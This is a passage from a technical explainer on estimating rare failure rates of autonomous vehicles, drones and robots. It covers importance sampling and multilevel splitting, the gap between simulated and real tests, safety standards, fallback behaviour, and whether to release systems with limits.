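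At ten seconds a run, 100 million runs amount to 32 years of simulated driving, or about 12 days on 1,000 computers working in real time. A company might pay for that once, but probably not for every software update. The cost rises as the car improves, because a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the car fails only when another driver cuts in sharply. This happens in one ordinary run in 100,000, and the car then fails one time in ten, so p is one in a million. Nearly all of the 100 million random runs contain no sharp cut-in and reveal nothing about the failure. Importance sampling makes the dangerous event common, here by putting a sharp cut-in into every run, and then corrects for the change with a weight:

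weight of a run = its probability in ordinary traffic ÷ its probability in the altered tests

estimate of p = sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

Each weight in this example is 1/100,000. In 900 altered runs, the car should fail about 90 times, so the estimated failure probability is 90 × 1/100,000 ÷ 900, or one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9 ÷ (900 × 0.1)), or 10%, the same as from 100 million unaltered runs.

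The weights correct for the change in how often each failure occurs. If the altered tests produce a failure 1,000 times as often as ordinary traffic does, each occurrence counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is therefore correct on average, as long as the altered distribution gives every possible failure some chance of occurring.

The simulation doesn't supply the figure of one sharp cut-in per 100,000 runs. The developer has to get it from records of real traffic.

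### Failures that the altered tests miss

Tests that always include a cut-in miss every failure that happens without one. Suppose the car also brakes too late for a stopped lorry, causing one more failure per million ordinary runs. The true failure probability is then two in a million, but the altered tests still give one in a million with an apparent error of 10%, and the 900 results contain no sign of the missing failures.

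Feng, Sun and colleagues state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that avoiding this bias requires the altered tests to give a probability above zero to every run that could occur in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. But a small probability may not be enough in practice. Suppose the altered tests produce the lorry failure once in 10,000 runs, with a weight of 1/100 each time. There is a 91% chance that 900 runs will include no such failure, and the estimate will then be about half the true value. If one occurs, it adds 11 in a million to the estimate, raising it to about six times the true value.

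The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions would equal the true failure probability. But a developer who runs the tests once will most likely get an estimate that is too low.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows the same problem in a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. As the failures become rarer, methods that adapt their tests step by step can easily overlook the third region and give a biased estimate. Adversarial searches can help reveal such omissions. If a search finds a crash that the altered tests would almost never produce, the developer knows that the altered distribution needs to be wider.

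### Finding the altered distribution

The ideal altered distribution contains only failed runs, in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, and a single run would give the exact answer. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, so they use the cross-entropy method, which approaches the ideal distribution in steps.

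Suppose the gaps that drivers leave when they cut in follow a bell curve with an average of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 8 metres. The car crashes if the gap is below 12 metres, which is 4.75 standard deviations below the average and happens in about one cut-in in a million. The method works as follows:

1. The software simulates 5,000 ordinary cut-ins and picks out the most dangerous 1%, which have gaps below about 31 metres.
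2. It moves the centre of the curve to the average of these gaps, about 29 metres.
3. It simulates 5,000 cut-ins from the new curve, and about 90 of them have gaps below 12 metres. It weights these to undo the first shift, averages them and moves the centre to about 10 metres.
4. It simulates a fresh set of cut-ins from the final curve and calculates the weighted estimate.

More than half of the final cut-ins end in a crash. Their weights are unequal, because ordinary drivers leave a gap of 2 metres far less often than one of 11 metres. Even so, about 540 final runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, in addition to the 10,000 runs the software used to find the curve. The same principle applies to real traffic scenes, which have many more variables than one gap.

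### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids having to choose a shape for the altered distribution. It breaks the rare failure into a series of more common events and multiplies their probabilities. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, six stages of one in ten are enough:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

The software starts with ordinary runs and keeps the most dangerous tenth, for example those with a time to collision below 4 seconds. It copies these runs to refill the set, then changes each copy slightly, perhaps by moving a vehicle or raising its speed. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the set representative of ordinary runs with a time to collision below 4 seconds. The most dangerous tenth of the new set might have a time to collision below 2.5 seconds, and the process repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

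If the runs within each stage are independent, the squared relative errors of the stages add up. With N runs in each of the six stages, the total is 6 × 9/N, so a relative error of 10% requires 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in total. In practice more runs are needed, because many runs in a stage are altered copies of the same few surviving runs.

| Method | Runs for a failure of one in a million | Runs for a failure of one in a billion |
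|---|---|---|
| Plain random testing | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Multilevel splitting, with independent runs | 32,000 | 73,000 |
| Importance sampling, if one altered run in ten fails and all weights are equal | 900 | 900 |

The last row leaves out the cost of finding the altered distribution, which usually rises as failures become rarer.

Splitting can miss failures that have no milder version. Suppose a camera works perfectly except when the sun is at one exact angle, where it fails to detect a lorry. Runs with the sun close to that angle don't look dangerous, so the early stages are likely to discard them. According to Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha's *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), the number of runs and the way the software varies them limit which kinds of failure splitting can discover.

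Norden and colleagues used splitting to test openpilot on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which happened in about one run in 10,000. Each run covered about 200 metres, so there was about one failure per 1,250 miles. For these rare failures, splitting reduced the variance of the estimated failure probability by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of random runs. For events more common than about one in 1,000, random testing was more efficient.

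The 1,250-mile figure applies only to busy highway traffic in this simulation. The simulated system also lacked the radar that most cars with openpilot use. The results were still useful for setting priorities. Failures occurred in both direct sunlight and heavy rain, but those in rain were typically twice as likely under the assumed conditions. In some of the sunlight cases, the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planner didn't respond cautiously enough and accelerated into the car.

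Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016) also used a form of splitting in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, to estimate how often an unmanned aircraft would come into conflict with other traffic. They report that it can reduce the number of samples by a factor of ten or more.

### A test on a simulated freeway

O'Kelly and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Neural networks trained to imitate traffic filmed on that road drove the five vehicles around the test car. To represent different driving styles, 404 numbers in the networks varied from run to run. The method shifted the simulation toward runs in which the other vehicles boxed in the test car and those behind it drove 20% faster.

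The altered tests produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing. That is a much smaller gain than in the cut-in example, and the cost of the search could cancel it. For a policy that used lidar, the estimates at the strictest threshold were:

| Method | Dangerous events per million runs, with standard error |
|---|---|
| 100,000 altered runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 100,000 random runs | 20 ± 14 |
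| 1.3 million random runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 |

Finding the altered distribution took another 500,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for random testing would have given a standard error of about 4.6 per million, roughly half that of the altered tests.

The method did better with a second policy, which drove mainly from camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. The search took only 20,000 runs. After that, 50,000 altered runs gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for the same number of random runs, which is a worthwhile gain even when the search runs are counted.

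### More road users and longer scenes

Importance sampling becomes less reliable as the tests alter more decisions, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its altered decisions. Suppose a driver makes a dangerous choice 1% of the time, and the altered tests raise this to 10%. A dangerous choice then has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 0.1, and a safe choice has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.9, or 1.1. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, is

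0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 1.1² = 1.09

For one decision, this is an increase of 9%. But a driver who makes ten independent decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds, and 1.09¹⁰⁰ is about 5,500. For five such drivers, the factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸. Most runs then have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few runs with very large weights.

Liu and Feng say this is why most importance-sampling methods handle only short scenes with few moving road users. O'Kelly and colleagues kept their calculations stable by limiting how far the altered traffic could differ from ordinary traffic. For example, they let the average of each of the 404 driving-style numbers move by no more than 0.01. This probably also limited how much they could increase the number of dangerous events.

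### Altering only the decisions that matter

Feng and colleagues avoid most of this growth by altering very few decisions (*Nature*, 23 March 2023 issue, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from CCAT, the research centre that helped fund the study). Their simulated drivers choose an acceleration or a lane change ten times a second, with frequencies taken from large recordings of Michigan drivers. At each step, the software estimates the risk of a crash within about a second. If there is almost none, everyone continues to drive normally and the weight stays the same. Otherwise, a neural network sets the probability, between 0.1% and 99.9%, that the most threatening vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre.

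The network learns these probabilities through reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours low variance in the final estimate. To counter the curse of rarity, Feng and colleagues remove non-critical moments from its training, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In the basic highway test, this removed 99.78% of time steps.

A version of the network trained only on its own altered tests underestimated the crash rate, because it got no data on dangerous manoeuvres that those tests left out. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments.

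On 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about one in six million ordinary runs and one in 310 altered runs. After weighting, the two sets of tests gave the same crash rate, and the same types and severity of crashes, within the precision of the experiment. To estimate the rate to within 30%, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs and altered testing needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. If all the crashes had had equal weights, about 9,400 altered runs would have been enough, so the unequal weights increased the number of runs needed roughly tenfold.

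The advantage of the altered tests shrank on longer trips. On a three-lane highway, they needed about 2,300 times fewer runs than ordinary testing for 400-metre trips and 940 times fewer for 25 km trips.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4 km highway loop and an urban track in Michigan. The car drove on a real road, but the surrounding vehicles existed only in a simulator, which moved them in response to the car, so the car could "crash" into them without damage. The estimates reached the 30% precision after 156 tests on the highway and 117 on the urban track. Ordinary testing would have taken a calculated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

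These speed-ups of more than 100,000 times apply to an easier problem than the one in the simulations. With the full model of Michigan drivers, even the altered tests would have required about 10,000 laps of the track, so the researchers used a simpler driver model. The resulting crash rates are for traffic that follows this simpler model. The simulator sent the positions of the virtual vehicles to the car by radio, so the tests covered its planning and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

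### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on commercial software and robots finds failures without calculating how often they would occur. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial driverless truck's software in a simulated cut-in, adding errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, so by the rule of three its chance of crashing could still be as high as 0.15%.

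Two search methods found crashes quickly. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors, caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method, which trains a diffusion model (a neural network that generates varied examples), caused nine crashes in 300 runs. Braking could not have prevented four of them, and the researchers attributed the other five to the truck's planner.

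The method with far more crashes was less informative about ordinary driving, because nearly all its crashes followed one pattern and required sensor errors that were much less likely under the assumed distribution. Neither method's crash rate is a failure probability, because Warner and colleagues did not weight the crashes to recover one. The assumed errors came from the specified limits on sensor error, not from measurements, so even a weighted result would describe a truck whose sensors only just met the specification.

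*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling for systems that have several failure regions and many variables. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimate with an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual formulas are exact only as the number of runs approaches infinity.

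*ROBOGATE* (2026) tests indoor robot arms by spreading 20,000 simulated runs evenly over a range of conditions, then adding 10,000 under conditions where the arms succeed between 30% and 70% of the time. The two arms succeeded in 33.3% and 74.3% of the evenly spread runs. These figures are not success rates for a real factory, where some conditions are far more common than others. A developer could calculate a factory's rate by weighting the results for each condition by how often it occurs on site. Comparable work on outdoor robots seems scarce, and for many outdoor machines, such as robot mowers, nobody seems to have collected data on how often each condition occurs.

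### The assumed behaviour of other drivers

All these methods estimate the probability of failure under an assumed distribution of ordinary behaviour, and extra runs can't correct a mistake in that distribution. In the first example, if real drivers cut in sharply ten times as often as the developer assumed, the true failure probability is ten in a million, not the one in a million that the software calculated. Flaws in the simulated physics or sensors can add further error to the estimate.

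Some events may be missing from the assumed distribution. In O'Kelly and colleagues' simulation, every vehicle started at between 10 and 20 metres per second, so a car that had already stalled in the lane had a probability of zero. Importance sampling gives such events a weight of zero. O'Kelly and colleagues, like Norden and colleagues, warn that the estimate is reliable only if the assumed distribution is accurate, though the dangerous scenarios the method finds can still help engineers.

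The shape of the distribution matters most in its tail, where recordings are scarcest. In the cut-in example, a bell curve with an average of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 8 put one gap in a million below 12 metres. A Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same average and standard deviation has a heavier tail. It puts about one gap in 1,200 below 12 metres, so the crash probability is more than 800 times higher. A developer with 300 recorded cut-ins would probably see no gap that small under either curve.

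Chen and colleagues measured this problem in recordings of human drivers and automated vehicles. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with the standard deviation of the prediction, and then checked how far the real acceleration deviated. On average, deviations of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a bell curve predicts. Their own formula gives the probability δ of a deviation larger than s standard deviations as

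δ = (1 + s/a)^(1/k), with a positive and k negative

The constant a sets the scale, and the tail gets heavier as k moves further from zero. This formula came much closer to the observed number of extreme deviations.

Part of the factor of 71,000 may come from errors in the network's predicted standard deviations. If Chen and colleagues compared the data with a standard bell curve, the factor implies that about 4% of the deviations exceeded five standard deviations. That is the most any distribution allows, and real data would hardly ever reach it. The network therefore probably predicted standard deviations that were too small in some recordings, which would make the tails look heavier than they are.

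The choice of formula greatly affected the number of simulated crashes. When Chen and colleagues simulated human drivers whose deviations followed a bell curve, no crashes occurred in 35.3 million miles. The real crash rate they cite, about two per million miles, would have produced about 70. A developer who tested a car among these simulated drivers would conclude that other people almost never cause a crash.

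With the power-law formula, the simulated drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which is consistent with the real rate. But the reported test statistic implies that this figure comes from only four or five crashes, so the simulation's true rate could be from about one to eight per million miles. Even if the rate is realistic, the drivers may crash for unrealistic reasons, and a test car might respond quite differently to a distracted driver than to one who brakes at random.

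Developers can at least measure how much the estimated failure probability depends on the behaviour they assume. With importance sampling, they can recalculate the weights under a different distribution without running new simulations, as long as the altered tests covered the situations that matter under that distribution. Sinha and colleagues also describe calculating the highest failure probability across a set of plausible distributions. In the cut-in example, a developer who can't tell the bell curve from the heavier-tailed one would have to report a range from one in a million to one in 1,200. The developer could narrow that range with more recordings of real cut-ins, but not with more simulated runs.

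## When is simulated evidence enough to let a machine operate?

A developer can use a flawed simulator to find faults or compare two versions of the software, because physical tests will usually follow. But a developer who wants to release a machine because it passed its simulated tests needs to know how often machines that pass in simulation fail in reality.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use "false confidence" for the result of a simulation missing a real failure, and "false alarm" for a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in testing driving systems. Although 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, only eight gave a pass/fail rate or a rate of disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving. Far more compared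 sensor data (107 studies) or driving behaviour (96). Those comparisons are a poor substitute for pass/fail or disengagement rates, because more realistic images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can decide whether a car that brakes late stops in time.

### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

A few researchers have run the same tests in simulation and on a physical machine. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a full-size Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a closed site in Concord, California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and went on. They simulated 1,294 versions with different timings, and in about 2% the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe. They then ran seven versions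 on the track with a dummy: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that passed but lay close to failures, and two that passed comfortably.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone in 11,160 simulated flights. The tests changed the flight mode at awkward moments, for example by having a pilot request manual control during take-off. They revealed seven faults in how the drone changed modes, and the researchers tried to reproduce six of them outdoors with a real six-rotor drone.

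In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested one driving system that steered by camera and another that used lidar.

| Test | Result in simulation | Result in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size car, two versions of the crossing | Unsafe | Unsafe in 5 of 8 runs |
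| Full-size car, five versions of the crossing | Safe | Unsafe in 1 of 15 runs |
| Drone, six faults | Fault present | Same fault in 4 of 6 tests |
| Small car with camera, obstacle on a bend | Failed 5 of 5 runs | Failed 0 of 5 runs |
| Small car with lidar, obstacle on a bend | Failed 0 of 8 runs | Failed 4 of 8 runs |
| Small car with camera, unfamiliar room | Failed 0 of 3 runs | Failed 3 of 3 runs |

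In these tests, a simulated failure was often a real one, but a simulated pass was less reliable than it looks. The full-size car was safe in 14 of the 15 runs that simulation had predicted would be safe. However, simulated passes greatly outnumber simulated failures, so even a low rate of wrong passes could account for most of the real failures. In 1,000 versions of the crossing, about 20 would fail in simulation, and perhaps 12 of those would be unsafe on the track. If only 2% of the 980 passes were also unsafe on the track, they would add nearly 20 more. The track tests can't rule this out, because they included only five runs of the versions that passed comfortably. All five were safe, but that is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

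Only one run that passed in simulation was unsafe on the track, and it was a near miss. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Part of the difference may have come from the track equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. In five track runs of another version of the test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Fremont and colleagues therefore ran simulations using the actual timings from the track. The simulated and real drives still differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst points, and they concluded that their simulator alone couldn't provide guarantees about the real car.

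The drone study could not measure false confidence, because the researchers repeated only faults they had found in simulation. Both faults that failed to appear outdoors involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, so the simulator probably modelled geofences badly. The researchers left out a fault caused by noise in the satellite signal, because they couldn't control the satellites. They also left out an eighth fault, in the autopilot, because landing in the required mode could have crashed the drone. The share of faults that reappear outdoors therefore applies only to faults that are practical and reasonably safe to reproduce.

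Even so, the simulation was useful. In 18 months, the drone's developers had found only one of the seven faults, despite thousands of hours of their own simulation and hundreds of real flights.

For the small car, Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the false confidence to perception. The lidar system's planner passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality when they gave it the true positions of the obstacles, so the problem was that the simulated lidar had been too accurate. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives a real track while software adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data. The failure counts then matched those in reality on every course, including the four failures in eight runs. The result is promising, but it comes from a handful of indoor runs. Mixed reality also still needs a physical car and a place to drive it, so it can't provide millions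 of tests.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Track time is scarce. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their equipment, and another half day for around 25 runs. Developers can find false confidence only by repeating on the track tests that the machine passed in simulation, though they naturally want to use the time on tests it failed. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), another study with a small vehicle, found that some failures appeared only in the real world. It recommends starting with the simulated passes in which the driving network was least certain.

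Developers can also base simulated tests on records of real operation. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Lugano, describes software that takes a drone's flight log and adjusts a simulated scene until the simulated flight resembles the recorded one. The software then changes the scene, searching for a version in which the drone crashes or flies dangerously close to an obstacle. Because the search starts from a real flight, its results are easier to believe than those of a search that doesn't.

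ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, adapted this software during a six-month evaluation. It revealed weaknesses that manual testing had missed, and the company now requires new software to pass these tests before release. This is a sensible use of an imperfect simulator, because a failure gives engineers a reason to delay a release and investigate, which does little harm if the failure is a false alarm. Software that passes goes on to the next check.

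### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

A developer who runs some tests both ways can use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, an established statistical method for reducing the uncertainty of an average. The estimate is

estimate = average real result + β × (average result of the extra simulated tests − average simulated result of the paired tests)

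The paired tests are those run both in reality and in simulation, and β is the weight given to the simulated results. Suppose a delivery robot completes 90 of 100 real routes. In simulation, it completes 94 of the same 100 routes but 92% of 10,000 others, so the 100 routes were evidently a little easier than average. With β at 0.8, the corrected estimate of the robot's real success rate is 90 + 0.8 × (92 − 94), or 88.4%.

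The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it overstated every success rate by the same amount, the error would cancel in the subtraction. What matters is whether it gives good results on the same routes as reality does, which the correlation ρ measures. With n paired tests, k extra simulated ones and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (variance of one real result ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k))

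If simulated tests are practically unlimited, the last factor approaches 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.19, so 190 paired tests are as informative as 1,000 real tests alone. The developer needs 206 paired tests if it runs 10,000 extra simulated tests, and 436 if it runs 1,000. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation reduces the number of real tests needed by only a quarter.

Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the scene, which can raise the correlation. They tried this on driving systems and a four-legged robot. The developer has to set aside some paired tests to train the model, unless suitable pairs are available from elsewhere. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to robots that handle objects.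 It selects the environments for real trials at random, which matters because a correction learned on convenient tests may be wrong elsewhere. If the delivery company ran paired tests only on dry routes, for example, the estimate would not correct for the simulator's errors in rain.

### Why the correction fails for rare failures

Suppose the robot's dangerous failures happen once in 10,000 routes. A sample of 1,000 paired routes then has a 90% chance of including none. If it includes none, every real result is the same, so the correlation can't be calculated. Software that puts the sample values into the formulas anyway will report a failure rate of zero with no margin of error. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 30 in 10,000.

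The developer might want to see 20 real failures to measure the correlation even roughly. That would take about 200,000 paired routes, which would already be enough to estimate the failure rate directly to within about 45%.

A high correlation is also harder to reach for rare failures than for ordinary performance. A simulator that reproduces every real failure but adds ten false alarms for each one would be very useful for finding faults. But the correlation between its failures and real ones would be only about 0.3, so it would save just 9% of the real tests.

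The developer also cannot assume that a correlation between simulated and real results in ordinary driving will hold in rare conditions. Simulated and real stopping distances may agree closely on thousands of dry roads but hardly at all on ice. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance, and validation also requires measuring the tail and testing known kinds of failure.

A developer can partly get around this for rare situations that it can stage. If a car fails in one staged lane closure in ten, 200 paired closures would include about 20 failures, enough for a rough estimate of the correlation in closures. The developer could then correct a large set of simulated closures and multiply the result by how often closures occur on the road. This doesn't help with situations nobody has thought to stage.

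### What safety rules ask for

No standard can require a test for a situation that nobody has imagined. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Simulation is most useful for known hazards, such as a flooded road, because an engineer can vary the depth, light and speed. It can also reveal some unknown hazards, as it did for the drone's developers. But a simulator can't show how many unknown hazards remain, because it contains only what somebody built into it or what it learned from data.

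Some hazards are known but can't be tested properly, such as interference with the drone's satellite signals. A developer can keep the machine away from the condition, add a second sensor that the condition doesn't affect, or design the machine to fail harmlessly. Each choice needs a justification that someone else can examine.

That justification is called a safety case, a structured argument that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should cover but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. A safety case for the drone might claim that a pilot can always take control. The simulated flights would refute this claim, because the drone ignored requests for manual control early in take-off. The same simulator would be poor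 evidence for or against a claim about the geofence, because the outdoor flights contradicted the simulated ones.

This approach makes assumptions explicit, but the developer usually writes the argument, and a reviewer may not notice what is missing from it. UL 4600 therefore also expects developers to monitor the machine in use and check whether the assumptions still hold.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle rules, has guidelines for assessing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. For example, a company that has checked its simulator only on dry roads at 15 metres per second would be expected to explain why the simulator's results also hold in rain at 25 metres per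 second. A separate United Nations regulation on automated driving was still a draft when experts reviewed it in 2026.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure permits idealised perception, meaning that the simulated car may receive the true positions of the objects around it. This is reasonable for testing braking or steering but, as the small car with lidar showed, it can hide the failures that a driverless car must avoid. The 2026 review points out that passing such a procedure doesn't show that a car's perception is robust.

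ISO 18497 applies to automated farm machinery and ISO 17757 to autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Both use the concept of an autonomous operating zone, an area to which the operator controls access. Controlled access reduces what a simulator has to model accurately, because a mine truck in a closed zone rarely has to predict what a pedestrian will do. But it also makes the safety case depend on fences, radio links and procedures, and testing the truck's software won't reveal an open gate. Access is also much harder to control in a field beside a public footpath than at a mine.

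None of these documents specifies how closely a simulator must match reality before a regulator should trust it. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for researchers to turn the general aims of ISO 21448 and the United Nations guidelines into measurable limits. They also want public sets of paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing, with separate results for routine cases and for those close to the limit. Without such results, an assessor has little basis for judging how many simulated passes to trust.

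Evidence can also become outdated, because a new camera, a retrained network or an updated simulator may break the agreement between simulated and physical results found in earlier paired tests. Repeating every physical test after each update would be impractical, so developers need to work out which tests a change affects. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose measuring how many wrong verdicts developers would miss by repeating only those tests.

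### Stopping and asking for help

A machine that detects trouble can be acceptably safe in situations nobody tested, provided it has a safe action to take. Usually that action is to stop. Stopping the blades of a robot mower removes nearly all the danger, but faster machines are harder to make safe this way.

A stopped car on a freeway is a hazard. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend limits the view to 100 metres, that driver can't stop in time. The taxi that stopped just past an entrance ramp on US 101 created this kind of danger for the traffic behind it. A better fallback is to leave the freeway or reach a wide shoulder, but this may take another minute of driving, so the machine needs enough working sensors, brakes and steering to keep going after a fault.

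A drone can't simply stop, because it can hover only until its battery runs low and must then land, possibly on a road or a playground. An immediate stop may even have to be forbidden. For example, a delivery robot on a railway crossing should keep going. A taxi that has just hit someone, however, should not move until it has located the person.

Fallback behaviour needs testing as much as ordinary driving does, because it runs when something has already gone wrong. When the researchers asked the simulated drone for manual control within a second of the start of take-off, it ignored the request in all 20 runs. It ignored 65% of requests made between one and five seconds after the start, and none made later. In the outdoor flights, the real drone began to land when told to, then abandoned the landing and flew to its next waypoint. In another test, it switched so rapidly between landing and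 continuing its mission that the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. A developer who had tested the landing command only in calm, steady flight might have listed it in a safety case as a dependable fallback.

An early warning gives a machine more time to find a good place to stop. MazraehKhatiri's monitor learns the normal pattern of a drone's control signals and raises an alarm when the pattern becomes unusual. Unusual patterns preceded up to 89% of unsafe states, sometimes by as much as 50 seconds, and up to 96% of the monitor's alarms about uncertain flying were correct. But these figures come from tests designed to be difficult. If only one delivery flight in 10,000 became unsafe and the monitor raised a false alarm on one safe flight in 100, false alarms would outnumber useful ones by more than 100 to one. The monitor would also miss a drone that flew into a cable while its control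 signals looked normal.

A remote assistant can help a machine that has stopped, but usually can't steer it around an emergency, because a car at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to understand the scene. The machine has to reach a safe state by itself before requesting help. A person can then often resolve in seconds what the software can't, such as whether a worker's wave means stop or go.

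The number of assistants limits how much help a fleet can get. If each of 3,000 taxis asks for 30 seconds of help every half hour, 50 assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes each taxi ask every three minutes, the same fleet needs 500. An operator could keep 500 people on duty for such rare events, but San Francisco's blackout suggests that operators should instead design the taxis to manage without an answer. Assistants also make mistakes, as the one in Michigan did over the school bus in Austin, so a safety case needs error rates for both the assistants and the software.

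### Release with limits, or hold back?

Developers and regulators can reasonably disagree about what to do when simulated evidence leaves uncertainty about rare failures. Waymo declined to suspend service in Austin over the school buses, while California barred the company's taxis from freeways.

The first argument for release with limits is that nobody can drive enough test miles in advance to measure the rarest harms. Waiting also causes harm if the machine is safer than what it replaces. By Waymo's own figures, its taxis have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. If people would otherwise have driven those miles, every million miles of delay means roughly three more injury crashes.

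That argument is much weaker for other machines. A drone that delivers toothpaste may replace a van trip or no trip at all, and a mower that runs at night replaces one that could run in the afternoon. Delaying these machines does little harm. Even for taxis, a good average on surface streets doesn't show any benefit on a flooded road or in a closed lane.

People who favor waiting also object that monitored use is an experiment on the public. Unlike the taxi's passengers, a road worker behind the cones has not agreed to take part. And a mistake in the shared software can repeat across the fleet before anyone corrects it.

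Starting with a small fleet reduces this last danger. Suppose a new release contains a defect that seriously injures someone once every million miles on average. If the company installed it at once on 3,000 taxis that each drive 1,000 miles a week, it would injure about three people a week. On 30 taxis, it would take about 33 weeks to injure one person on average. The company would take just as long to discover the defect if it waited for an injury, so a limited release depends on milder warning signs. If the same defect made a taxi enter a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, the 30 taxis would do so about three times a week, and the company could withdraw the release long before the first expected injury.

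This works only if there are warning signs and somebody notices them. A small fleet gets no useful warning of a defect that does nothing for a million miles and then kills someone. A small fleet in one city also can't represent other cities. Jang's insurance model has a separate term for how each software version performs in each city, because software developed mostly on Phoenix's streets may do worse at San Francisco's denser junctions.

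Much of the disagreement therefore depends on facts about particular conditions, and an operator can decide separately for each set of conditions. Limited release seems justified where the machine has a good record in ordinary operation, near misses are common enough to reveal a defect, and stopping is usually safe. Where a first failure could easily be fatal and would come without warning, holding back is the better choice until paired tests show that the simulator can be trusted there. A taxi might meet the standard for limited release on city streets in light rain but fail it on a freeway at night with the same software.
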